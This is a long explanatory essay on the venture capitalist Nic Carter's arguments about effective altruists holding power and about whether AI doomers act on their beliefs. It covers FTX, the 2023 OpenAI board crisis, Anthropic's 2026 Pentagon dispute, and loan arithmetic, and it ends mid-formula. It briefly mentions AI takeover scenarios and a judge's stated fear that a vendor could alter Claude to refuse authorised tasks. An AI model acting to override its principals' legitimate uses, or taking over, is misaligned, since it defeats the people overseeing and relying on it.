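# Nic Carter on AI doom, effective altruism and growth

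## Who Nic Carter is and what he invests in

Nic Carter is an American venture capitalist who backs cryptocurrency companies and writes essays about money, energy and government. In recent years he has also started disputes about artificial intelligence. He argues that nobody should entrust power over AI to effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also says that people who predict an AI catastrophe do not live as though they expected one. He thinks a society is better off using more electricity and computing.

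Carter is a crypto investor, and crypto went through two of the same disputes before AI did. The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022 ruined Sam Bankman-Fried, then the best-known donor in effective altruism, whom Carter says he criticised in public when hardly any other venture capitalist would. Bitcoin mining, in which warehouses of computers run day and night to earn new coins, was accused of wasting electricity years before AI data centres were, and Carter spent much of those years answering the charge. He already had readers and held most of his positions when the argument reached AI.

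### Career and writings

Carter has a philosophy degree from the University of St Andrews and a master's in finance from Edinburgh, according to *About*, the page on his website that lists his jobs and investments (Carter, 2020). (The page is dated May 2020 but mentions events of 2023, so he has updated it since.) Between the two degrees he worked in journalism and publishing, including a job at a corporate law magazine that he remembers paying about $40,000. Carter writes in *Stories by Nic Carter*, his essay feed on Medium, that he grew bored with this work around 2015 and took the Edinburgh course partly to get into the Bitcoin business. A statistics assignment there made him want a large, clean set of data on many blockchains, the public ledgers on which cryptocurrencies run. This led him to co-found the data firm Coin Metrics in 2016, which the trading company Talos later bought. He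 is now a general partner at Castle Island Ventures, which had roughly 80 companies in its portfolio in late 2024, and he co-hosts the podcast On The Brink.

He has published on Medium, in the crypto news outlet CoinDesk and in Pirate Wires, an online magazine about technology and politics. He also writes a Substack newsletter, Murmurations II, which replaced one he ran on a platform that Twitter has since closed. His long essays mostly deal with banking, Bitcoin mining, stablecoins (digital tokens that hold a fixed value, usually one dollar) and proof of reserves, a way for a crypto exchange to show that it holds enough assets to cover what it owes its customers.

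At their best, these essays trace a widely repeated number to its source. In October 2023 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Hamas had raised millions of dollars in crypto, and more than 100 members of Congress signed a letter that put the sum, for Hamas and a second group, at over $130 million. Carter traced the figure to Israeli seizure orders for digital wallets. Some of those wallets probably belonged to money changers with many other customers, so the total that passed through them was not the amount Hamas had raised. He offered a bounty for outside analysis and promised to publish whatever it found. He later added a note that Elliptic, the firm behind most of the figure, disputed his volunteers' claim that it had counted some transfers twice. The essays are often abusive (he treats academics who disagree with him as frauds and journalists as dim), but a reader can check the steps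 in his argument.

His writing on AI contains much less that can be checked. Most of it is short posts on X, under a handle that appears as both @nic_carter and @nic__carter, and some of those posts survive only in excerpts. Posts this short rarely include their premises, so anyone who wants to test the argument has to supply them and may end up with a better or worse argument than Carter made.

### The positions in dispute

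Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good. Its members include philosophers, donors, charity researchers and a fair number of people who work on AI. Some prioritise reducing the risk that AI destroys humanity, while others work on global poverty or the treatment of farm animals. Not everyone in the movement agrees with prioritising AI risk. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, a discussion on the movement's forum, one long-time sceptic says it is fair to doubt the shift towards AI safety, because the problem may not be tractable and it is unclear whether safety work has improved the course of AI. Others in the movement want AI developed faster. Critics of "effective altruists" as a body therefore need to specify which ones they mean.

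AI doom is the view that advanced AI is likely to kill or permanently disempower humanity. Some AI researchers hold it, as do writers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of it for two decades. "Doomer" is usually their opponents' word for them. More people hold related views. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of two of the largest EA grant-making and charity-research organisations, worries about the risk but doesn't treat the outcome as settled. In the interview *Holden Karnofsky on how AIs might take over* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he takes the possibility of a takeover seriously even for AIs no smarter than people. The interview also covers why AI with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, and where safety researchers are overconfident.

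AI researchers, executives and forecasters often state their p(doom), the probability they give to AI causing such a catastrophe. These numbers may not be comparable, since two people may mean different things by catastrophe or have different deadlines in mind. A person's p(doom) alone is also a poor guide to the policies they favour. Someone at 10 per cent is not a doomer on the definition above, but might still want strict rules, since few people would board an aircraft with a 10 per cent chance of crashing.

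Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement, named in response to effective altruism, that wants AI and technology in general developed as fast as possible. It is popular among software engineers and technology investors. Degrowth is the view, held mainly by some ecological economists and environmental activists, that rich societies should deliberately reduce production and energy use. The reasons for degrowth and for AI doom are unrelated, though the two are easy to confuse because both lead to the conclusion that someone should build less. A person can fear AI and still want far more power stations, and many effective altruists are enthusiastic about economic growth. A good argument against degrowth therefore doesn't weaken the case for AI risk.

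### Operation Choke Point 2.0

Carter's distrust of officials comes from a particular case, Operation Choke Point. The Justice Department began it around 2013 under President Obama, pressing banks to cut off legal but disfavoured industries, chiefly payday lending. Carter says the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many banks, took part through insinuation and threats, never through published rules. The Justice Department ended the programme in 2017.

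In early 2023, soon after FTX fell, Carter argued in Pirate Wires that regulators under President Biden were using the same method against crypto, which he called Operation Choke Point 2.0. In a second article that May, he alleged that the FDIC and other agencies had secretly limited crypto firms to 15 per cent of a bank's deposits. He also held that the government, out of hostility to crypto, had unjustly finished off Silvergate and Signature, two banks that served the industry.

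Carter set out his evidence again in November 2024, in an essay defending the investor Marc Andreessen, who had just said on Joe Rogan's podcast that about 30 technology founders had lost their bank accounts. Much of the evidence is testimony. A bank abruptly closed the accounts of Castle Island itself, which Carter describes as an ordinary fund dealing only in conventional money. He writes that all of its portfolio companies had the same trouble, and executives from Kraken, Gemini and other crypto businesses told similar stories. This testimony is good evidence that banks were dropping crypto firms, but weaker evidence of why. A bank that had seen FTX collapse and then depositors run from Silvergate had its own reasons to avoid such customers, and American banks don't have to explain why they close an account. Carter needs evidence like the deposit cap to show that the orders came from Washington.

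Regulators denied the charge. In a joint statement in January 2023, the three main federal banking agencies warned banks about the risks of crypto but said they neither prohibited nor discouraged banks from serving any lawful class of customer. New York's regulator denied that it had closed Signature because of crypto. The Federal Reserve's inspector general blamed Silvergate's closure on the bank's dependence on crypto deposits, rapid growth and poor risk management.

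Lee Fang and Ryan Grim, journalists who criticized Andreessen, had a narrower complaint. They pointed out that the agency he had named, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had spoken out against "debanking", and they suspected him of wanting lighter rules for companies he owned. Carter conceded that Andreessen had overstated the bureau's role, and he put the main responsibility on the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Comptroller of the Currency. But he went through the bureau's 50 most recent settlements, found none about the loss of a bank account, and concluded that the bureau had talked about the problem without acting on it.

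After the crypto exchange Coinbase sued for them, the FDIC released letters in which its supervisors had asked banks to pause crypto activity or not to expand it. In February 2025 the agency's new leadership published a much larger set, and a House subcommittee held a hearing with Carter's phrase in its title. The letters showed more private pressure on banks than the public statements had suggested. But many of them concerned products that banks wanted to offer, such as letting customers buy Bitcoin, and a supervisor can object to those without objecting to a crypto company having a payroll account. The letters make Carter's general account much more believable than it was in 2023, but they do not establish the 15 per cent cap or that Silvergate would otherwise have survived.

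He was angriest that the pressure came as hints to companies' banks, because a company can challenge a law or a published rule, but a hint gives it nothing to challenge. In *Defending Bitcoin*, a What Bitcoin Did podcast episode about the affair, he urged the harmed firms to sue together so that a court could examine the decisions, and he thought they could win. The same worry applies to any scheme that lets officials decide case by case who may train a powerful AI model.

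Carter held this outlook before Choke Point. In September 2021 he praised Scottish banking between 1714 and 1844, when private banks issued their own notes with no central bank above them. Rivals collected one another's notes and presented them all at once for gold, which punished any bank that had issued too many. Shareholders were personally liable for losses, and when the Ayr Bank failed in 1772, repaying its creditors ruined several of its partners. Carter concluded that competitors and owners with their own money at risk can police a market better than a regulator. Whether this applies to AI depends on who bears the loss. The Ayr Bank's partners could sell their land to repay depositors, but no AI developer could compensate the victims of the kind of catastrophe doomers describe.

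### His stakes in AI, and what they prove

Carter discloses several dozen personal investments, and at least two of them gain directly from the growth of AI. CoreWeave rents out the specialised chips that companies use to train and run AI models. Lancium builds sites that combine data centres with the large power supplies they use. Both companies sell more if AI companies build quickly, and a pause or a slow licensing system would hurt them, so Carter's public argument is in line with his financial interest.

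It is hard to tell how strongly they do so. The page gives no amounts or dates, and it lists direct stakes under the same heading as holdings through funds in which he is one investor among many. CoreWeave might be a large part of his wealth or a negligible one. The list also doesn't show whether he invested in AI infrastructure because he already believed in it or came to believe in it afterwards. Investing because he already believed in it would be rather to his credit.

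Carter has taken both sides on whether conflicts of interest matter. In the essay on Andreessen he wrote, "Whether or not the motives of the messenger are pure is irrelevant." Eight months earlier he had attacked John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas, because Griffin's paper on crypto scams used tools from a company Griffin owned, although the paper disclosed this on its first page. In 2022, when a White House report on crypto mining cited researchers who sold their services to rival cryptocurrencies, Carter called reliance on conflicted estimates "an absolute dealbreaker".

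These are consistent if a conflict of interest matters a great deal when readers have to take a claim on trust and much less when its premises are public, which is a sensible rule anyway. Part of Carter's complaint about Griffin was that the company's tracing method was secret, so readers couldn't check the result. In the same 2022 essay, he quoted a Lancium executive who said that developers could ask to connect enormous projects to the Texas grid at no cost, so the queue of requests greatly exaggerated future demand. The executive had an interest in the subject, but anyone could check the point against the grid operator's public procedures.

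By that rule, Carter's shares don't refute his claim that effective altruists have misused power, or that doomers behave inconsistently, since other people can examine the conduct he describes. The shares are a reason for caution when he forecasts how much electricity AI will need or reports what founders have told him privately. They may also affect what he leaves out, because an investor in data centres has little incentive to look for the best case against building them. The rule applies equally to his opponents, some of whom earn salaries from AI companies or from charities that exist to reduce AI risk.

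## Why he says effective altruists should not be trusted with power

Carter mostly makes this case by pointing at people and companies, so a reader has to rebuild the general argument. In its simplest form it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Effective altruists believe that they act for the good of humanity and can work out what that good requires.
2. People who are sure of this will break ordinary duties, to customers or shareholders or an elected government, when they think enough is at stake.
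3. Anyone who controls other people's money, a powerful company or a weapon must keep those duties even when he thinks he knows better.
4. Therefore effective altruists should not control any of these things.

Carter states the conclusion himself, most plainly about AI and weapons. The premises are a reconstruction, roughly the minimum needed for the conclusion to follow. The argument depends mostly on the second premise, a claim about how people behave. A case supports that premise only if an effective altruist broke a duty because of the conviction, not if a dishonest person merely happened to be an effective altruist.

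A weaker argument is that effective altruists, whatever their motives, have run institutions badly and trusted the wrong people. Better boards and auditors could fix that, but if the problem is their character, no board would be enough.

### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried went into finance to give money away. As a student he met William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, who suggested he might do more good by earning a fortune and donating it than by working for a charity. Bankman-Fried founded the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and the exchange FTX in 2019. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022, according to *Timeline of FTX collapse*. Effective altruists ran this grant-making fund, and MacAskill advised it unpaid.

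On 2 November 2022 CoinDesk revealed how heavily Bankman-Fried's companies depended on FTT, a token created by FTX. Customers rushed to withdraw their money and FTX could not pay, because Alameda had taken about $8 billion of their deposits. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The collapse also destroyed billions of dollars that Bankman-Fried had earmarked for good causes, as Kahn (2022) reported in Fortune.

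In *Let's Actually Commit to Proofs of Reserve This Time, OK?*, published three days after the bankruptcy, Carter (2022) called on exchanges to adopt proof of reserves. Suppose an exchange owes Ann 5 bitcoin, Ben 3 and Carla 2, a total of 10. To prove its assets, it names its wallets and signs a message with each wallet's secret key to show that it controls them. Anyone can then look up the wallets on the public blockchain. If the wallets hold 7 bitcoin, the exchange is 3 short.

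The exchange also has to prove that it owes customers 10 bitcoin, which is harder. It could leave Ben off its list, report debts of 7 and look fully backed. To prevent this, it combines all the balances into one published code that lets each customer check that the total includes his own balance without seeing anyone else's. If Ben checked, he would find his balance missing. The exchange could instead invent a fourth customer with a balance of minus 3. The total would fall to 7 and every real customer would still find the right entry, so a sound scheme must rule out negative balances. The exchange might also borrow 3 bitcoin for the day of the test, which is a reason to repeat the test often and without warning.

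The negative balance resembles what happened at FTX, where the software let Alameda's account, but no ordinary customer's, fall far below zero. Even a crude test would probably have exposed the shortfall. John Ray, who ran FTX through its bankruptcy, said the exchange held about 0.1 per cent of the bitcoin its customers believed they had there.

Carter's remedy does not depend on the character of whoever runs the exchange. It would catch an altruist, a thief or an incompetent bookkeeper equally well, so if it works, customers have much less need to know which of these is in charge. That is hard to reconcile with the argument that one group of people should be kept away from money altogether. No comment by Carter on effective altruism itself is known from that month.

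The better evidence for the second premise came out later, at the trial. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had pleaded guilty, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and did not think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" fitted within utilitarianism. Utilitarianism holds that the right act is the one that produces the most total happiness. The Prindle Institute's *FTX, Effective Altruism, and Ends Justifying Means* explains that the theory forbids no kind of action outright, so even theft could be right if the results were good enough.

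In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying it. Bankman-Fried was willing to play repeatedly. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02 (0.51 × 2), so a person who cares only about expected value never has a reason to stop. But the chance of surviving ten rounds is 0.51¹⁰, or about 1 in 840. Someone who accepts that risk might well take similar risks with customers' deposits.

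MacAskill replies that Bankman-Fried learned none of this from effective altruism. In the conversation summarised in *Sam Harris and William MacAskill on SBF & EA*, he says that the disaster happened in spite of the movement's ideas, and that its spokesmen had consistently taught that the ends do not justify the means. They had said so in print before the collapse. In a later interview on the podcast Clearer Thinking, he drew on research into white-collar criminals, most of whom do not weigh costs against benefits or think of what they are doing as fraud. If Bankman-Fried was like them, the philosophy had little to do with his fraud, and people with no particular beliefs drift into fraud the same way.

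This is plausible, but it doesn't rebut Ellison's testimony, and a movement can teach a prohibition while its style of reasoning weakens that prohibition. Wenar (2024), in *The Deaths of Effective Altruism*, criticizes the philosophy itself and accuses its followers of counting the lives they save while ignoring the harm they do. Some of the movement's own backers were harsher than MacAskill. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the movement's largest donor, said that effective altruism had either encouraged Bankman-Fried's conduct or given him a convenient excuse for it, and that both were bad. Beaty and Gamboa (2022), in *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried’s ‘effective altruism’ mindset for FTX troubles*, covered his reaction within days of the bankruptcy.

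Bankman-Fried told a Vox journalist that his talk about ethics had been largely a front. If that is true, he is better described as someone who found ethical ideals useful for winning trust than as someone whose ideals overrode his duties.

The governance argument is stronger here. In 2018 a group of Alameda's early staff, many of them effective altruists, quit over Bankman-Fried's conduct and his handling of risk. Time magazine reported in 2023 that some of them had warned leaders of the movement, who went on to take his money and let him benefit from their reputation. Effective altruists don't all reason alike, since some were among the first to object to him and others ignored the objection. But an institution that does nothing about such a warning has a governance problem, whatever its philosophy.

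Some critics think the problem persists. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) notes that Manifund, a fundraising body within the movement, recently hired Ellison for its administrative staff, which caused considerable uproar. An administrative job carries far less power than control of customers' deposits, and she had given prosecutors much of their case. But hiring her was still an odd choice for a movement trying to show it had learned to be careful about whom it trusts.

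### The OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a statement quoted in *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (2023), the board said it dismissed him because he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The statement did not mention any danger from AI. No post by Carter from those days about the dismissal has been found.

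Many technology investors immediately blamed effective altruism. Helen Toner, a director who worked at a Georgetown University research centre, had been employed by Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest grant-maker. Tasha McCauley, another director, sat on the board of a British effective altruist charity. *OpenAI's alignment problem*, published by Platformer, describes both women as having worked in the movement. But the board had six members and a majority needed four, so Toner and McCauley could not have removed Altman without two more votes. Those came from Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, neither of whom was known as an effective altruist.

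The best evidence for Carter's second premise is a remark that the *New York Times* attributed to Toner. When executives warned the board that the company might collapse, she answered that its destruction could be consistent with its mission. To an investor, that sounds like exactly the fanaticism the premise describes, but a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its governing documents put the mission of benefiting humanity ahead of profit and disclosed this to investors in advance. A director who let an ordinary company fail for humanity's sake would be betraying its shareholders, but OpenAI's rules in 2023 prohibited directors from putting shareholders first.

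The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the affair for OpenAI and reported in March 2024. It found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between him and the directors had broken down, not because of worries about product safety or the pace of development. It concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. The review deserves some caution because OpenAI published only a summary, and Altman was running the company again by then. Still, OpenAI is unlikely to have invented the finding that the old board was entitled to dismiss him, since it does not flatter Altman.

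WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted hastily, without making a full inquiry, warning the main people affected or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had not foreseen how much the decision would destabilise the company. Nearly all of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. Toner and McCauley then gave up their seats. This was bad governance and a reason not to trust those directors with a similar decision, but it is weak evidence of zealotry. Two people with ties to effective altruism also lost formal power over a very valuable company in less than a week, because employees and investors refused to go along.

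### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Carter left a clearer record on Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. People disagree about whether it counts as an effective altruist company. Its president, Daniela Amodei, has said she does not identify with the term. But she is married to Holden Karnofsky, who works there, and FTX and Alameda invested $500 million in Anthropic before they failed.

The quarrel was over how the US military could use Claude. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the facts as an appeals court later set them out. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department, which now calls itself the Department of War, to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts.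 On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept, and Amodei refused.

On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a finding that a supplier endangers military systems. The designation restricts the supplier's use in defence work. Three days later the Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. Posting about the dispute on X between 6 and 9 March, Carter called the company a "liability" and mocked the idea of "AI safety" staff having a say over military targets.

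The joke misdescribes what Anthropic asked for. The company's limits ruled out two kinds of use, but within the permitted kinds, officers would choose targets without asking Anthropic's staff.

The worry behind it is serious, however, because somebody has to decide whether a given system counts as autonomous warfare, and a supplier that decides this gains some influence over operations. *In Claude We Trust?* (Thayer 2026) defends the Pentagon's position, arguing that no company should dictate the terms of war, least of all a rich one with an ideology, and that the job belongs to the federal government, including Congress. Software adds a difficulty that rifles do not, because its maker can change how it behaves after delivery. Judge Gregory Katsas relied on that point when he upheld the designation, writing that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would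 not perform tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press).

The judge was describing something Anthropic might do. Anthropic had actually kept restrictions that its customer knew about, declined to drop them, and gone to court. Bankman-Fried's customers did not know he was using their deposits, whereas the Pentagon knew what Anthropic would not agree to and could buy from other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI also had contracts to supply the Pentagon with AI, and that workers at OpenAI and Google had signed a letter supporting Amodei. A firm that openly turns down business on principle has not broken a duty to anybody. To make this episode fit the second premise, Carter would have to hold that a defence supplier has a duty to allow any lawful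 use the government asks for, and few suppliers of any kind have accepted that.

The courts have split. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had used two different legal powers against it. In August a federal judge in California ruled in one of them that Claude posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September the appeals court in Washington, DC, upheld the other designation 2–1, in an opinion by Katsas.

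In October Anthropic asked all of that court's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence that they were hostile, and that Hegseth had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

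Carter's sympathy for the Pentagon is hard to reconcile with his view of Operation Choke Point 2.0, in which he thinks officials used their power over banks to punish a lawful industry they disliked. One difference is that he complained, according to the summary on CoinDesk's *Nic Carter* page, that the pressure on banks came with "no official communication from any regulator", whereas Hegseth acted in writing under a named statute, and Anthropic could challenge him in court. Carter can also consistently distrust financial regulators and still think that war is the government's proper business.

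That defence is sufficient if Carter meant only that the Pentagon should find a supplier with fewer conditions. But the designation also barred military contractors from using Claude in their defence work. It put pressure on Anthropic through the firms it did business with, as Carter says the banking campaign did to its targets. The California judge concluded that the motive was to punish criticism.

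The Pentagon has since made its dislike explicit. *P(doom)* (Mathur, 2026) recounts that on 16 September an account linked to the Pentagon posted on X that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". If a bank regulator had posted the same about Bitcoin, Carter would have seized on it. By the standard he applied to crypto, the designation should have troubled him, however little he thought of the company.

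### Whether three cases make a rule

Bankman-Fried violated his duties, and some evidence suggests that his philosophy helped him do it. The OpenAI directors badly handled a decision that was theirs to make. Anthropic refused a contract term. Only the first is the kind of case that would support the argument. Critics also picked all three because they were notorious, so the cases are poor evidence of how effective altruists usually behave with power.

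A fairer test would count the cases in which nothing went wrong. The philosopher Peter Singer, one of the movement's founders, points out in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* (2026) that donors guided by charity evaluators such as GiveWell have directed $1.4 billion to charities that they expect to save over 340,000 lives. Singer was answering the Pentagon's attacks and naturally chose the movement's best work, but his example still involves a lot of other people's money that has not gone missing.

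The test also needs a comparison group, and Carter's own industry, crypto, provides one. The lender Celsius and the stablecoin issuer Terraform Labs both collapsed in 2022, costing customers billions of dollars. A founder of each later pleaded guilty to fraud, and neither was an effective altruist. Since so many crypto frauds had no philosophy behind them, one fraud by an effective altruist is weak evidence that the philosophy raises the risk.

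Defenders of the movement often reply that ideas should not be blamed for the people who hold them. Masley (2026), in *3 thoughts on effective altruist communication*, compares effective altruism to an interest in markets or in a particular philosopher, which guarantees nothing about how a person behaves. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, adds that the public judges the movement by its loudest minority, and that many members, even some who work on AI safety, do not believe AI will kill everyone. Both points counter guilt by association, but they don't address the second premise, that the ideas themselves change how people behave once they have power. Answering that premise requires evidence about conduct, and neither side has gathered much.

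The premise also applies to more people than Carter wants it to. Revolutionaries and missionaries are often certain that they are serving humanity, and so are founders who think that building AI quickly will cure disease and end poverty. If such certainty disqualifies a person from power, it also disqualifies many accelerationists.

Distrust of effective altruists also does not lead to any particular policy on AI. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, distrusts them for nearly the opposite reason to Carter's. He thinks they have grown too close to the AI companies and too willing to hand the future to machines, and he wants other people to lead the opposition to AI.

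Carter's governance argument is stronger than his argument from character, and it matters more now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public, on 19 November 2026. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, objects that the sale made millionaires and billionaires of many employees who are effective altruists or sympathetic to the movement. If they give on the scale that Bankman-Fried promised to, a few people will again decide where a great deal of money goes. Carter's proposal of November 2022 suits that situation better than his later posts do, because it calls for whoever holds the money to open their accounts to inspection and does not depend on judging their motives.

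## Why he doubts that people who predict AI doom believe it

On 15 May 2025 Carter posted on X that people who predict AI doom don't live as though they expect it. No copy of his exact words has turned up. The closest record is Blockchain.News' paraphrase for crypto traders, *Nic Carter Questions AI Doom Predictions* (2025). By its account, he doubted self-described "p_doomers", who say AI could end humanity within three years, because they have not run up large debts or taken up dangerous activities.

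This is an argument from revealed preference, which means inferring what people believe or want from what they do rather than what they say. Someone who expects the world to end in 2028 has no use for savings after that date, no reason to fear debts due after it, and fewer years to lose in an accident. So he should borrow, spend and take risks, and if he does none of this, he probably doesn't expect the end. The inference works only if a sincere believer would be better off behaving this way. For debt, that depends on how likely he thinks doom is and on the terms of the loan.

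### What the loan is worth

Suppose a doomer borrows $100,000 for three years at 10 per cent, with nothing to repay until the end. If the world survives, he owes $133,100 (100,000 × 1.1³). If it doesn't, he owes nothing. Let p be his probability of doom within the three years, and suppose that he is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about the average result, and that he values a dollar in three years as much as a dollar now. The loan then pays if

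100,000 > 133,100 × (1 − p)

which requires p to exceed about 25 per cent, or roughly 9 per cent a year. Inflation helps the borrower. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, the threshold falls to about 18 per cent over the three years.

Many prominent worriers put the risk well below this. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic working on how to give AI the right goals, puts the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Ten per cent over a decade is only about 1 per cent a year. Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI doom, puts his p(doom) at 50 per cent, but whether he should borrow depends on the period that covers. If the risk is spread evenly over 20 years, it is only about 3.4 per cent a year, too little for the loan to pay off. At the other extreme, the psychologist Paul Bloom describes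 a computer science professor who cheerfully told a festival audience that AI had a 99 per cent chance of wiping out humanity in about ten years.

The table applies the same loan to forecasts like these, assuming that the risk is equal in every year and ignoring inflation.

| Stated risk of doom | Risk per year | Average result of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent in ten years | 1 per cent | loses $29,000 |
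| 10 per cent in three years | 3.5 per cent | loses $20,000 |
| 10 per cent in one year | 10 per cent | gains $3,000 |
| 50 per cent in three years | 21 per cent | gains $33,000 |
| 99 per cent in ten years | 37 per cent | gains $67,000 |

Carter's challenge is fair to the professor and to anyone else who thinks the chance of doom by 2028 is more than one in four. It doesn't work against Hubinger, who would be foolish to take the loan by his own estimates. The same reasoning applies to pensions. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) asked whether to bother with one, but at those odds a saver still has about a nine in ten chance of living past 2030.

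### Why a believer might still not borrow

Most people are risk-averse. An extra dollar is worth less to someone who is already spending freely than to someone who is short of money. Economists often model this by measuring well-being as the logarithm of spending. Suppose a man would otherwise spend $200,000 over the next three years and $200,000 over the three after that. With the loan, he spends $300,000 in the first three years and, if the world survives, has $66,900 for the next three. On the logarithmic measure, the loan is worth taking only if he puts the chance of doom above about 63 per cent. If he puts it at 50 per cent, he does best to borrow about $33,500. Risk aversion is therefore a good reason for a doomer to borrow modestly, but it doesn't explain why someone who puts doom at 50 per cent would borrow nothing.

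Lenders are a bigger obstacle. Few banks would lend $100,000 without security and wait three years for the first payment. An ordinary personal loan requires monthly payments from the start, so if doom comes late in the third year, the borrower has already repaid most of it. Credit cards are easier to get, but at 22 per cent interest the risk-neutral threshold rises to about 45 per cent.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, argues that a normal life is worth living even if the risk is high. He compares the worry to fear of nuclear war during the Cold War, which in his view gave most people no reason to change their lives radically unless they could affect the risk. A parent who thinks this way won't gamble the family's house on a forecast. Someone who expects to live only three more years may still want all of them, and so has reason not to skydive without a reserve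 parachute.

Doomers often say that they would rather spend money on preventing the catastrophe than on enjoying themselves first. This explains why they don't buy luxuries, but it is a poor excuse for not borrowing. If money spent on safety now could save everyone, a believer has more reason to borrow, because he can donate the loan to safety work. *The Economics of p(doom)*, a paper that models the trade-off between faster growth and extinction, concludes that society is "significantly underinvesting" in reducing the risk (*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025)), and anyone who agrees should want to spend sooner. A better excuse is that prevention takes years of work by people whom others trust. Bankruptcy would damage that work, and if the work succeeds, they will still have to repay the debt.

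### How worried people behave

Some people who predict AI doom do roughly what Carter says they should. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extinction from AI, told Wong (2025), in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, that he does not save for retirement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has said the risk is why his family had not paid off its student loans and why he bought a car on the longest finance he could get. He said he would accept a cheap $10,000 loan if someone offered it, but he had not looked into borrowing seriously because he found the task unpleasant, which is an ordinary reason and compatible with almost any belief about AI.

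Skipping a pension is also a better test than Carter's loan. It needs no lender's consent, and pension savings are locked away for decades, so even a moderate yearly risk of doom adds up. If that risk is 3.5 per cent a year, the chance of reaching a pension 30 years away is about one in three.

Careers are harder to fake than forecasts. Soares worked at Microsoft and Google before spending more than a decade on AI risk. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, when the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years training models at Anthropic and OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reported. How much he gave up depends on how many shares he kept, and he may have been entitled to keep them. The economist Jakub Growiec (2026) told a safety seminar in *Economics of Transformative AI* that he used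 to study economic growth on the principle of "the more, the better" and now also studies AI takeover and extinction. His example is weaker evidence of conviction, because a professor gives up much less by changing research topic than an engineer does by resigning, and AI is a fashionable subject.

Carter would have a stronger case against the people who stay. Hubinger wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", yet he works for a company that builds the most advanced AI. He would presumably reply that somebody will build it anyway and that safety researchers can do the most good inside a leading company. That may be correct, but someone who stayed because he enjoyed the job would say the same thing, and Hubinger's conduct doesn't help an outsider tell which reason is his.

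There is some evidence on how people behave when they expect to die early. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, review four studies:

- In Malawi, researchers compared places and times in which a new AIDS treatment was available. Where people could expect to live longer, they saved more and spent more on education.
- In an experiment, also in Malawi, researchers corrected people's overly gloomy beliefs about life expectancy, and those people then invested more in crops and livestock.
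- Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.
- In a US survey, people who were pessimistic about their survival saved less, even after the researchers allowed for income, education and attitude to risk.

These findings support Carter's premise that people who expect to die early behave differently. But the people in these studies cut back on saving and schooling, and the review does not mention spending sprees. If doomers are like them, their belief would show up in missed pension contributions, which outsiders rarely see. Carter's observation and the example of Soares are both anecdotes, and nobody appears to have compared the savings of people with a high p(doom) with those of similar people without one.

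### What interest rates show

Economists have tried a version of Carter's test on whole markets. If investors expected extinction, they would have little reason to save, and borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract money. Chow and colleagues use a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

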